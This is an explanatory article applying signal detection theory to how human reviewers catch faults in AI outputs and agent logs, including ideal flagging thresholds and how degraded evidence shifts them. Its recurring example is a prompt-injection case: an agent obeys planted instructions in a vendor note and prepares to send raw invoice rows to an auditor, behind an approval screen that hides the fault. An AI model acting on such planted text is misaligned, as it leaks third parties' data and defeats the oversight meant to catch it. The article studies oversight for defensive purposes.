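# How degraded evidence shifts human judgement when reviewing AI outputs

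## Reviewing AI output as a detection problem

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer decides, from imperfect evidence, whether something is present. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for radar screens and faint sounds, and researchers now also apply it to X-ray readers, baggage screeners and eyewitnesses. It measures how well the observer can tell whether the thing is present or absent, and separately, how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes. A plain accuracy score combines the two.

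People who review AI output face a detection problem. They read an answer, some code, or the record of a task that an AI agent carried out on its own using software tools, and they decide whether something is wrong. Often the evidence is incomplete, or so long that nobody reads all of it. Poor evidence can make reviewers worse at telling faulty work from sound work. It can also change how readily they object, which is a separate problem that needs a different remedy.

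These decisions matter partly because the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its operation or output calls for it. Someone must notice an error before they can intervene on it.

### One request and its four outcomes

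*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that looks easy. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads planted instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The reviewer must approve the request or flag it.

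A fault here means what the reviewer is looking for, either an error or an action that the user or developer did not allow. A review has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the output contains a fault and whether the reviewer reports one.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| The work contains a fault | Hit | Miss |
| The work is sound | False alarm | Correct approval |

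Textbooks call the last cell a "correct rejection", because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. That name is confusing when rejecting the work means flagging it. Some AI papers also call the approval of a wrong output a "false positive", but in the table it is a miss.

The hit rate H is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. These two rates are enough because the other two, the shares of faulty and sound items that the reviewer does not flag, are 1 − H and 1 − F.

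The theory explains these rates by assuming that every item leaves the reviewer with some amount of apparent evidence that something is wrong. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a walker on a foggy night who hears footsteps, half sees an outline and catches a trace of perfume, and combines them into a single strength of evidence that someone is coming. A reviewer of the invoice task might likewise combine an oddly large attachment with a vendor note that reads strangely. Sound work sometimes looks worse than faulty work, so over many items the apparent evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for faulty work centred higher. The reviewer picks a threshold, k, and flags whatever exceeds it. On this view, a reviewer can miss a faulty item because it really did look fine, and not only through a lapse or a guess.

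### From counts to d′ and c

The standard model gives both curves the same spread and measures everything in units of that spread (one standard deviation, or one unit of "noise"), starting from the average for sound work. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas are then:

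d′ = z(H) − z(F)

k = −z(F)

c = k − d′/2 = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The criterion, c, is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two curves. When c is zero, the reviewer is biased neither towards nor against flagging. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the reviewer is inclined to.

These conventions vary between authors. Landy uses c for the quantity written as k in the formulas above. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people take advice from an AI and counts accepting the advice as the "yes" response, so a negative c there describes a person who tends to accept it. Comparing published values therefore requires knowing which response each study counted as "yes".

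Landy works through an observer who faces 60 trials with a signal and 60 without, and who scores 47 hits and 21 false alarms. Read these as 120 reviews, half of them of faulty work. The hit rate is 47/60, or 0.783, and the false-alarm rate is 21/60, or 0.35. Their z values are 0.784 and −0.385. So d′ is 0.784 + 0.385 = 1.169, k is 0.385, and c is −0.20: middling discrimination, with a slight lean towards flagging. (A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z value. The usual repair adds half a trial to each of the four cells, which in this example would lower d′ only to 1.147.)

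The same reviewer could have produced very different rates with a different threshold. If told to flag anything slightly doubtful (k = 0), the reviewer would catch about 88% of faults and flag half of the sound work. If told to flag only when nearly sure (k = 1.5), the reviewer would catch 37% of faults and flag 7% of the sound work. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each value of d′ has its own curve, and changing the threshold only moves the reviewer along it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for chance performance, 1 for perfect performance and about 0.80 for this reviewer. Researchers often trace the curve by asking for confidence ratings and treating each step on the rating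 scale as a threshold. The best point on the curve depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose a company tests two equally accurate reviewers on 100 items, 80 of them faulty because it built the test largely from known failures.

| | Faults flagged (of 80) | Sound items flagged (of 20) | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 64 | 4 | 80 | 1.68 | 0 |
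| Reviewer B | 76 | 16 | 80 | 0.80 | −1.24 |

Both reviewers judge 80 of the 100 items correctly. Reviewer A tells faulty work from sound work fairly well. Reviewer B does this poorly and catches more faults only by flagging nearly everything. Someone who flagged all 100 items without reading them would also score 80, because 80 of them are faulty. If the two reviewers moved to ordinary work in which one item in twenty is faulty, and still flagged faulty and sound items at the same rates, A would still be right 80% of the time, but B would be right about 24% of the time.

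Accuracy can also mislead by differing between people who are equally sensitive. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people on a memory test. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and the other has rates of 0.98 and 0.50. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, but the second person's accuracy is 74% rather than 84% because they say yes more often.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject another model's restaurant recommendations, with the evidence of any error always in view. They varied the trace, the account of the recommending model's steps shown to the overseer. As the trace grew more detailed, hit rates (faulty recommendations rejected) stayed at 99% or above, but the false-alarm rate (sound recommendations rejected) rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model. This is the opposite of the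 common worry that a long, thorough-looking trace makes an overseer gullible, and a test made up only of faulty recommendations would have missed it. Chen and colleagues interpret the change as a shift of criterion with detection intact. With hit rates so close to 100%, however, estimates of d′ depend heavily on the correction for extreme rates, so the rise in false alarms is better supported than the claim that detection was unaffected.

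### From radar operators to AI overseers

Signal detection theory began as a problem about receivers. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how an observer should decide whether a voltage that varies over a set interval is noise alone or a signal plus noise. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Spike Tanner applied their mathematics to the study of the senses and David Green and John Swets extended it. Radar operators faced this kind of problem when they had to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen was a plane or nothing. Green and Swets set out the general theory in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. *John Swets*, his award citation from the Association for Psychological Science, traces the theory further back, to radar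 experts of the Second World War.

Signal detection theory added a principled use of false alarms. Experimenters since Gustav Fechner in 1860 had measured sensitivity mainly by hits, with rough corrections for people who said yes too freely. Diagnostic medicine took up ROC analysis in the 1970s and 1980s. Reader studies in radiology, in which several radiologists judge the same cases with known answers, draw on this analysis.

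Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that overseeing AI is a detection problem. Laws and guidelines call for effective human oversight, which they take to mean oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system. A person cannot do this without reliably detecting errors, which for Langer and colleagues include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Detection depends on the person's sensitivity, or ability to tell errors from correct outputs, and on their tendency to report an error when they perceive some evidence of one. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either of these. So a regulator or employer who learns that overseers miss errors still has to find out whether the cause is low sensitivity or reluctance to report. Better information might help someone who cannot tell which outputs are wrong, but it may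 do little for someone who can tell and is reluctant to say so.

This argument is conceptual, and experiments are needed to show that one of the two quantities can change without the other when people work with AI. Benk and Miller (2026) ran one such experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some explored the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation, and others received recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people who worked alone, depending on the design. Knowledge of the task was associated with better discrimination but had no effect on the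 criterion.

The experiment only loosely resembles reviewing an agent. Each person had only ten test trials, and the "signal" was a theme in a word puzzle rather than a fault in an AI's work. Still, the interface shifted people's criterion, and the shift did not show up in their accuracy.

### Three ways to degrade the evidence

"Poor evidence" covers at least three conditions, and each changes the two curves differently. Suppose that with good evidence the averages for sound and faulty work are 2 units apart, the spread is 1, and the reviewer flags anything above the midpoint. The evidence then gets worse in two ways, while the reviewer's threshold stays at the same point on the original scale.

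| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Added noise (the spread doubles) | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Removed signal (the distance halves) | 50% | 16% | 1 | +0.5 |

**Added noise** makes both sound and faulty items vary more in how suspicious they look, so both curves widen and the reviewer makes more errors of both kinds. A plausible example is the rambling reasoning that many models write before they answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores such text on length, repetition and backtracking, and cites evidence that verbosity adds to human readers' mental load. Reviewers can come to doubt a correct answer because the model reversed itself five times before reaching it, or trust a wrong one because the reasoning was tidy. Experiments would need to test whether rambling widens both curves or mostly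 hides the passage that would reveal a fault.

**Removed signal** hides whatever would distinguish a fault, so faulty items look more like sound ones. Misses rise, but false alarms don't change. The bare approval prompt in the invoice case is an extreme example. The reviewer would have seen the same tool, recipient and file name if the agent had put only summary totals in report.csv. Even a skilled reviewer will flag identical screens at the same rate, so d′ is zero for this fault.

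The last column of the table shows c rising from 0 to +0.5 in the bottom row, although the reviewer has not changed, because c is measured from the midpoint and the midpoint has moved. An experimenter who looked only at c would wrongly report that people grow more reluctant to flag when a display hides things. The threshold k is misleading when noise is added instead, because it falls from 1 to 0.5 only as a result of the unit of measurement doubling. An experimenter therefore cannot establish from either number alone that reviewers have changed how much evidence they demand.

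**Scattered evidence** is different again, because every piece of it is clear. Hossain and colleagues also describe a full log of the agent's events in time order. One entry records that the agent selected raw rows, and the same screen shows the user's restriction and the pending request to send the file. The reviewer has to notice that these facts belong together, in workflows that run to as many as twelve steps. Integration noise is the error that arises when a person combines many differing pieces of evidence, even though each is clear. Reviewers can miss a faulty request by overlooking the link between steps, or flag a sound one by connecting steps that are unrelated. Making each entry easier to read would do little to prevent either error. Hossain and colleagues propose instead to connect the facts for the reviewer, by stating that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that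 the pending action would send it to the auditor.

Real displays mix these conditions, and some don't fit any of them neatly. In one version of their experiment, Chen and colleagues stripped the labels that tied each customer review to a restaurant. This takes information away, as removed signal does, but it also hides the evidence that a good recommendation is good. Hiding evidence can therefore make sound work look worse, as well as making faulty work look better. In about 60% of the false alarms in that version, the overseer complained that they could not tell which option the evidence described.

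### Where the analogy strains

Reviewers of AI work look for many kinds of fault, from a wrong figure to a data leak, and a single d′ can badly misdescribe how well they detect them. Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which are evident from the request itself, from cumulative ones like the invoice case. If a reviewer flags 90% of local violations, 10% of cumulative ones and 10% of sound requests, d′ is 2.56 for local violations and zero for cumulative ones. Pooling equal numbers of each gives a d′ of 1.28, which doesn't describe the reviewer's performance on either kind. It is better to compute d′ separately for each kind of fault against a shared false-alarm rate, as Landy describes for signals of different strengths. Mixing kinds of fault also tends to make the distribution for faulty outputs wider than the one for sound outputs,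 whereas the standard model assumes equal spreads. For such cases, Wixted suggests the area under the ROC curve or measures that allow unequal spreads.

Whether an AI output contains a fault can depend on who sets the standard, unlike whether a plane was present. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness, and the same flag may be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another. Ordinary tasks have a milder form of the problem. In three studies of people checking a computer-using agent, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that users' criteria for a correct result were subjective and changed as they went along. For example, a user may not have decided whether a table of totals per supplier counts as a "summary total" until the question comes up. In such cases, d′ measures how well the reviewer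 agrees with whoever wrote the answer key.

The observer in the 1954 problem received the whole voltage signal over an interval fixed in advance, but a person reviewing a long trace chooses where to look and when to stop. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers who described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb, and a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on. A reviewer who stops before the decisive line and one who reads it and lets it pass both produce a miss, so the counts used to calculate d′ and c don't distinguish the two cases. An experimenter who wants to know which happened must also record what each reviewer opened and for how long.

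## Where the threshold for flagging should sit as evidence weakens

How readily a reviewer should flag an output depends on how common faults are, how harmful each kind of error is, and how well the evidence separates faulty outputs from sound ones. Signal detection theory combines these factors in one formula, which *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox.

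### Deriving the ideal criterion

Let p be the base rate, the share of reviewed items that contain a fault. The harm of a miss is how much worse the outcome is when the reviewer approves a faulty item instead of flagging it. The harm of a false alarm is how much worse the outcome is when they flag a sound item instead of approving it. In the invoice case, a miss discloses the suppliers' data and a false alarm delays a report.

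Having looked at an item, the reviewer should flag it if approving it has the higher expected cost:

P(fault | evidence) × cost of miss > P(sound | evidence) × cost of false alarm

Landy gets from here to a threshold with Bayes' rule. The odds that the item is faulty, once the reviewer has seen it, equal the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often faulty items produce that much apparent evidence than sound items do. So the reviewer should flag when

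likelihood ratio > β, where β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)

The likelihood ratio is 1 at the midpoint, where the two bell curves cross. If the curves have equal spread, it grows exponentially from there, and at a distance c above the midpoint it is e^(d′c). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the ideal criterion:

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)]

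Stated as a probability, the same rule is that the reviewer should flag an output whenever the chance of a fault exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. That threshold is 50% if the two are equally bad, 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and about 1% if it is a hundred times as bad. In a mammography example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts on any probability of cancer above 5% finds 80% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2% finds 95% of cancers but raises a false alarm for 50% of healthy women. Under the rule, the 5% cut-off is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 2% cut-off is right if it is 49 times as bad.

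### Why weaker evidence calls for a more extreme criterion

β contains only the base rate and the costs, so it stays the same when the evidence gets worse. The ideal c does not, because the formula divides by d′. Suppose that 10% of items are faulty and the two errors cost the same. The odds are then nine to one against a fault, and the reviewer needs evidence that multiplies them ninefold before flagging.

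At d′ = 2, each unit of apparent evidence multiplies the odds of a fault by about 7.4, so an item must lie at least 1.1 units above the midpoint to be flagged. The average faulty item lies 1 unit above it, so a little under half of faults reach the threshold. At d′ = 1, each unit multiplies the odds by only 2.7, so the threshold rises to 2.2 units. The average faulty item now lies half a unit above the midpoint, and few faults reach the threshold. At d′ = 0.5, the threshold is 4.4 units, which about two faults in 100,000 would reach.

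The table gives the ideal reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate, in that order, when 10% of items are faulty.

| | Equal costs | A miss costs 9 times as much | A miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2 | 46%, 2% | 84%, 16% | 99%, 58% |
| d′ = 1 | 4.5%, 0.35% | 69%, 31% | 99.8%, 97% |
| d′ = 0.5 | near 0, near 0 | 60%, 40% | near 100%, near 100% |

In the middle column, the costs exactly offset the base rate, so β is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the ideal criterion stays at the midpoint however weak the evidence becomes. In the other two columns, weak evidence pushes the reviewer towards the response that the base rate and costs already favoured. That means approving nearly everything when the costs are equal and flagging nearly everything when there is a hundredfold cost.

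Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, explain the effect with someone crossing a cluttered room barefoot. Dimming the lights doesn't change the number of objects on the floor or how much it hurts to step on one, but it makes obstacles and clear floor look more alike. The person therefore walks more cautiously, treating more patches of floor as if something were there. In a numerical example with β fixed at 4, their ideal c rises from 0.7 to 1.2 as d′ falls from 2.0 to 1.1.

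*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* also points out that researchers can misread the criterion of someone with poor discrimination. An extreme criterion looks like a second problem but may be a sensible adjustment to the first. An ordinary criterion may be the real second problem, because it can mean the person hasn't adjusted. The paper therefore measures bias as the distance between a person's criterion and the one that would be ideal given their d′. An employer who compares reviewers working from full logs with reviewers working from summaries should do the same, since a c of zero is ideal only when the ideal β is 1.

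### When approving everything is correct

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are faulty, and missing a fault is as bad as flagging a sound item. A reviewer who approves everything unread makes 100 errors. The ideal reviewer makes about 70 errors at d′ = 2 and about 99 at d′ = 1, so reviewing at d′ = 1 prevents only about one error. A reviewer at d′ = 1 who keeps the criterion at the midpoint misses 31 faults and flags 278 sound items, for a total of 309 errors.

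Psychologists ran into this problem with clinical tests. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) asked whether a test led to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. They found this hard to answer for most published tests because the published reports almost never included base rates.

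Near-universal approval can therefore be the correct response to useless evidence, and a high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. In the invoice case, the bare approval prompt looks the same whether the attachment holds summary totals or raw rows, so d′ for that fault is zero and only the base rate and the costs are left to decide on. If a leak costs 50 times as much as a needless interruption, the break-even base rate is 1 in 51. A user whose agent leaks data in 1 request out of 200 should approve every prompt, and a user whose agent does so in 1 out of 40 should flag every one. Neither user's decisions separate the leaks from the sound requests, so an organisation shouldn't count this kind of approval as a safeguard. (A reviewer who can ask for more evidence or decline to judge has a better choice than these two.)

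Weak evidence is more useful when the decision is otherwise close. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are bad and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Approving everything and flagging everything then do the same harm, equivalent to 900 false alarms. An ideal reviewer reduces this to 286 at d′ = 2, 555 at d′ = 1, and 722 even at d′ = 0.5. A poor log may therefore be worth reading for an irreversible action, even if the same log would hardly be worth opening for a trivial one.

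The most extreme results depend on the two curves being bell-shaped and equally wide, and Wixted notes that real data often depart from this. Some faults may be blatant even if the average fault is almost invisible, and the reviewer should still flag those. For example, a transfer to a prohibited recipient deserves a flag even if the screen doesn't show where an attachment came from.

### Finding the base rate and the costs

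The formula is easy to apply once p and the cost ratio are known, but organisations often haven't settled either. A worked example in the National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* shows how much p matters. In the example, finding a slow-growing cancer early gains a patient half a year of life and a false positive takes away 0.05 years, so a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive. At a prevalence of 10%, the best cut-off catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 17% of healthy people. At 1%, the best cut-off for the same test catches 42% of cancers and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people.

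The best threshold depends on how common the condition is, but Swets and colleagues found that the makers of HIV blood tests had ignored this. The makers set thresholds for screening donated blood, and nobody changed them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If costs are constant, the ideal β (the likelihood ratio above which a result should count as positive) falls from about 3,000 to nearly 1 across that range. A company makes the same mistake if it tunes its reviewers on a collection of known failures and then assigns them to routine traffic, where failures are much rarer.

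The relative harm of misses and false alarms is harder to pin down because it depends on values as well as facts. Herzog (2016) observes in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to state the ratio behind their decisions, or are unaware of it. However, we can infer a ratio from what they do. The reviewer in Landy's example had a d′ of 1.169 and a c of −0.20. On a test where half the items are faulty, that criterion is ideal for someone who thinks a miss is about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. In ordinary work with one faulty item in twenty, the same criterion would be ideal only if a miss were 24 times as bad. Asking a manager whether they agree with the second ratio may be more productive than asking them to state one outright.

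When nobody sets a threshold, people set their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had more than 250 technicians inspect them for cracks using ultrasound or eddy-current displays. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. A missed crack in an aircraft wing endangers lives, which favours flagging freely, but cracks are so rare that doing so would ground an unworkable number of sound planes.

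A threshold based on the cost ratio also accounts for one error being worse than the other, which accuracy ignores. In one of Lynn and Barrett's simulated settings, half the items are targets and false alarms lose more points than misses. The criterion that earns the most points gets 82% of decisions right, while the neutral criterion gets 84% right but earns fewer points, so a reviewer rewarded for accuracy alone would have the wrong threshold.

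### What a fixed threshold does under added noise and removed signal

Suppose the reviewer no longer adapts perfectly, but keeps flagging any item whose apparent evidence exceeds k = 1.5 even when the evidence degrades. The earlier comparison of added noise and removed signal also used a fixed rule, but a less strict one. With good evidence, sound items again average 0, faulty items average 2 and the noise is 1. When the evidence degrades, either the noise doubles or the average for faulty items drops to 1.

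| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Added noise | 60% | 23% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Removed signal | 31% | 7% | 1 | 1.0 |

Discrimination falls equally in both cases, but the measured criterion moves in opposite directions even though the reviewer's rule never changed. Lee, Denison and Ma (2023) explain in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* why one cannot tell from hit and false-alarm rates whether such a rule has changed. An experiment yields two numbers, d′ and c, which depend on three unknowns: the threshold, the noise, and the average evidence from a signal. Unless the experimenter knows the noise or the average independently, many combinations of the three fit the same results.

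Whether removed signal or added noise does more harm depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, 100 of them faulty, the fixed rule makes 91 errors with good evidence, 129 with removed signal and 244 with added noise. If both types of error are equally bad, added noise does more harm because it creates so many false alarms. Approving everything unread would make 100 errors, fewer than the rule makes under either kind of degradation. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, removed signal does more harm. Its errors are then as bad as 682 false alarms, compared with 565 for added noise, which is close to the minimum of 555 possible at that d′.

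Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the ideal threshold, k. When 10% of items are faulty and misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the ideal k is 2.1 with good evidence, 2.7 with half the signal removed, and 5.4 with the noise doubled. The ideal criterion, c, is 2.2 in both degraded cases, but a reviewer facing doubled noise needs a threshold on the apparent evidence twice as high as one facing a halved signal to reach it.

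The reviewer can make either adjustment only if they know the evidence is poor. Landy makes a related point about experiments that mix strong and weak signals at random. The observer can't tell which strength is coming, so they have to use a single threshold, and weaker signals lower the hit rate without affecting false alarms. A reviewer of agent logs is in this position if some logs omit steps and nothing on the screen marks the omission. A reviewer can see that a rambling or contradictory log is poor. Labelling omissions would help the reviewer choose a threshold, even if nobody could recover the missing steps.

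### How many flags are correct

Whoever receives the flags wants to know what share of them are right. That share is

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. When faults are rare, F dominates, because nearly all the items are sound. Suppose 1% of items are faulty and the reviewer with k = 1.5 examines 10,000 of them. With good evidence they raise about 730 flags, of which 69 (9.5%) are correct. Removing half the signal leaves 31 correct flags out of about 690, or 4.5%. Doubling the noise gives 60 correct flags out of about 2,300, or 2.6%. The noisy display catches nearly twice as many faults as the display with missing signal, but someone has to investigate more than three times as many flags.

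In other fields too, most alarms are false when the target is rare. Swets and colleagues describe HIV screening of a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom carry the virus. Of those who test positive on both the screening test and a confirmatory test, six out of seven are uninfected. The paper also cites an estimate that a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, would have raised 5 million false alarms for each real bomb in standard operation.

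A stricter threshold raises the share of flags that are correct but misses more faults, so a low share of correct flags can be optimal when misses are much worse than false alarms. At d′ = 2 and a 1% base rate, an ideal reviewer who treats the two errors as equally bad is right in two-thirds of their flags but catches only 10 of the 100 faults. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal reviewer catches 84 and is right in about 5% of their flags.

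A lenient threshold may not be sustainable, though. According to Swets and colleagues, aviation officials have asked whether one true alarm in twenty is enough to keep pilots responding quickly to cockpit warnings, and the Federal Aviation Administration once ordered a shutdown of collision-warning devices because they distracted pilots and controllers. The formula gives every false alarm the same weight. If people stop acting on flags after the first few hundred mistaken ones, each further false alarm also makes the correct flags less useful, and the threshold should be stricter than the formula implies.

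## What people do with their threshold when evidence is noisy

An ideal reviewer moves their threshold when the evidence gets worse. Psychologists have disagreed for more than two decades about whether people do the same or apply one fixed standard to clear and noisy evidence. With a fixed standard, added noise makes a reviewer flag sound work more often, even though they have not decided to be stricter. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments in which people briefly see striped patches on a screen, so it applies to reviewers of AI output only by analogy. However, these experiments control the quality of the evidence far more precisely than a study of people reading logs could.

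### The case for a single threshold

In 2000 and 2001, the vision researchers Gorea and Sagi asked people to detect a faint pattern, or a small increase in a pattern's contrast. The pattern appeared either alone or alongside another pattern of different contrast. According to Lee and colleagues, people's false-alarm rates differed between the two arrangements. Gorea and Sagi concluded that people can't keep a separate threshold for each item in a display, so they use one for all of them.

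Rahnev and colleagues built on this idea in 2011. They showed observers four patches, one in each quarter of the screen. Each diagonal pair contained either visual noise alone or noise with a faint striped pattern, called a grating. An arrow pointed to the diagonal observers should attend to. After the patches had appeared, a second arrow pointed to the diagonal they should judge, which was sometimes the unattended one. The experimenters adjusted the contrast until d′ was about the same for attended and unattended patches. Even so, observers said "present" more often for unattended patches, whether or not a grating was there. Researchers call this "subjective inflation" because people report seeing more than their performance justifies. The effect persisted when the experimenters paid observers for accuracy and told them after every trial whether they were right.

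A single threshold explains this result if inattention makes the internal signal more variable. Suppose an attended grating produces 2 units of evidence on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and an unattended grating, shown at higher contrast, produces 4 units with a standard deviation of 2, so that d′ is 2 for both. A person who applies the same threshold of 1.5 to both gets 69% hits and 7% false alarms for attended patches, but 89% hits and 23% false alarms for unattended ones. Their c is therefore 0.5 for attended patches and −0.25 for unattended ones.

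### Why those results fit a moving threshold too

The four percentages also fit someone who moves their threshold. Suppose inattention triples the noise instead of doubling it, and the unattended grating produces 6 units of evidence. A threshold of 2.25 for unattended patches then gives the same hit and false alarm rates. The experimenter can't tell the two people apart, because nobody has measured the noise inside the observer's head. Lee and colleagues report that critics raised this objection to Gorea and Sagi's work in 2002, because the pair had assumed that the noise stayed constant across contrasts.

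Lee and colleagues work out which thresholds are consistent with the 2011 result. When d′ is matched, a lower c for unattended patches means only that the threshold is lower relative to the noise. The threshold itself might have stayed the same, or it might have risen by less than the noise did. In both cases, the person raises more false alarms when the evidence is noisy, but the remedies may differ. Someone who already raises their threshold for noisy evidence may only need to know more about how noisy it is.

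Lee and colleagues set two requirements for an experiment that could distinguish a fixed threshold from a moving one. Experimenters must know how the stimulus maps onto the scale that the observer uses to decide, and observers must benefit from moving their threshold. Many standard tasks fail the second requirement. If someone has to say whether a grating tilts left or right, and both are equally likely, the best dividing line is vertical however blurred the grating is, so they have no reason to move it.

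Denison, Adler and colleagues (2018), in *Humans incorporate attention-dependent uncertainty into perceptual decisions and confidence*, used a task that meets both requirements. Twelve observers learned two categories of tilted gratings, both centred on horizontal. Tilts had a standard deviation of 3° in one category and 12° in the other, so a nearly horizontal grating probably belongs to the narrow category and a steeply tilted one to the wide category. For an observer with perfect vision, the best boundary is about 5° either side of horizontal. If the observer perceives tilt with 10° of noise, gratings from the narrow category often look steeper than they are, and the best boundary moves out to about 13°.

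On each trial, a cue pointed either to one location or to all four, and then four gratings flashed for 80 milliseconds. The observer had to categorise one of them, which was not always the one the cue had picked out. Observers' category boundaries were on average 7.5° further out for unattended gratings than for attended ones, though the shift varied widely between people (standard deviation 7.8°). A model with fixed boundaries fitted the responses much worse than one that adjusted them to the uncertainty. Simple rules that widened the boundary as uncertainty grew fitted the responses at least as well as the full probability calculation, so people may adjust without calculating probabilities.

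Other experimenters have made the noise measurable by adding so much of it to the display that the observer's own noise hardly matters. Lee and colleagues describe two such studies, by Zak and colleagues in 2012 and by Rahnev in 2021. Both generally found that people used different thresholds for clear and noisy conditions, but that these were closer together than they should have been, which the experimenters called "criterion attraction". In the 2012 study, people who had been told how the experiment worked came closer to the ideal than people who had not.

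The best-controlled experiments are therefore better explained by people partly adjusting their threshold than by people keeping it fixed. The dispute is not fully settled, because these experiments asked people to sort clearly visible items into categories. Denison and colleagues allow that thresholds may have stayed fixed in the older studies, where people had to decide whether a very faint pattern was present. Looking for a fault in an AI output is arguably more like those older tasks. Lee and colleagues called for a detection task that meets both of their requirements.

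### Faint evidence and discordant evidence

Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, asked whether people adjust to some sources of noise but not others. They compared integration noise with encoding noise, which arises when each piece of evidence is hard to make out. The basic task was the same in all six experiments. Participants saw a ring of eight gratings for 150 milliseconds, judged whether the average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise of horizontal, and then learned whether they were right.

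In the baseline condition, the gratings had high contrast and all tilted by the same amount. The experimenters made the task harder either by lowering the contrast, which made every grating faint, or by keeping the contrast high and varying the tilts with a standard deviation of 10°, which made the gratings discordant. Each change reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points, with no significant difference between the two. An observer who knew their own accuracy would therefore have had equal reason for caution in both harder conditions.

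The first two experiments, with 20 people each, tested whether participants used the base rate. On half the trials, a letter on the screen showed which of the two answers had a 75% chance of being correct. On the other half, it showed that both were equally likely. The ideal criterion becomes more extreme as d′ falls, so worse evidence should widen the gap between people's criteria when the cue favours one answer and when it favours the other, whatever made the evidence worse.

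The gap widened for faint gratings, as it should have. For discordant gratings it was narrower than in the baseline condition, so people relied less on the base rate even though they needed it more.

| | Faint gratings | Discordant gratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with baseline | About 12 points lower | About 12 points lower |
| Reliance on the base rate, compared with baseline | Greater | Smaller |
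| Stated confidence | Fell with contrast | Stayed well above accuracy |
| Opting out when allowed | More often than for discordant gratings | Less often than for faint gratings |

In the second experiment, people also stated the probability that each answer was correct, under a scoring rule that rewarded honest estimates most. They were more confident about discordant gratings than about faint ones, even though they made as many mistakes on both. Their confidence in the discordant condition still fell below baseline, because they took longer to answer and treated slowness as a sign of doubt. Once the analysis accounted for response time, the variability of the tilts had no effect on confidence.

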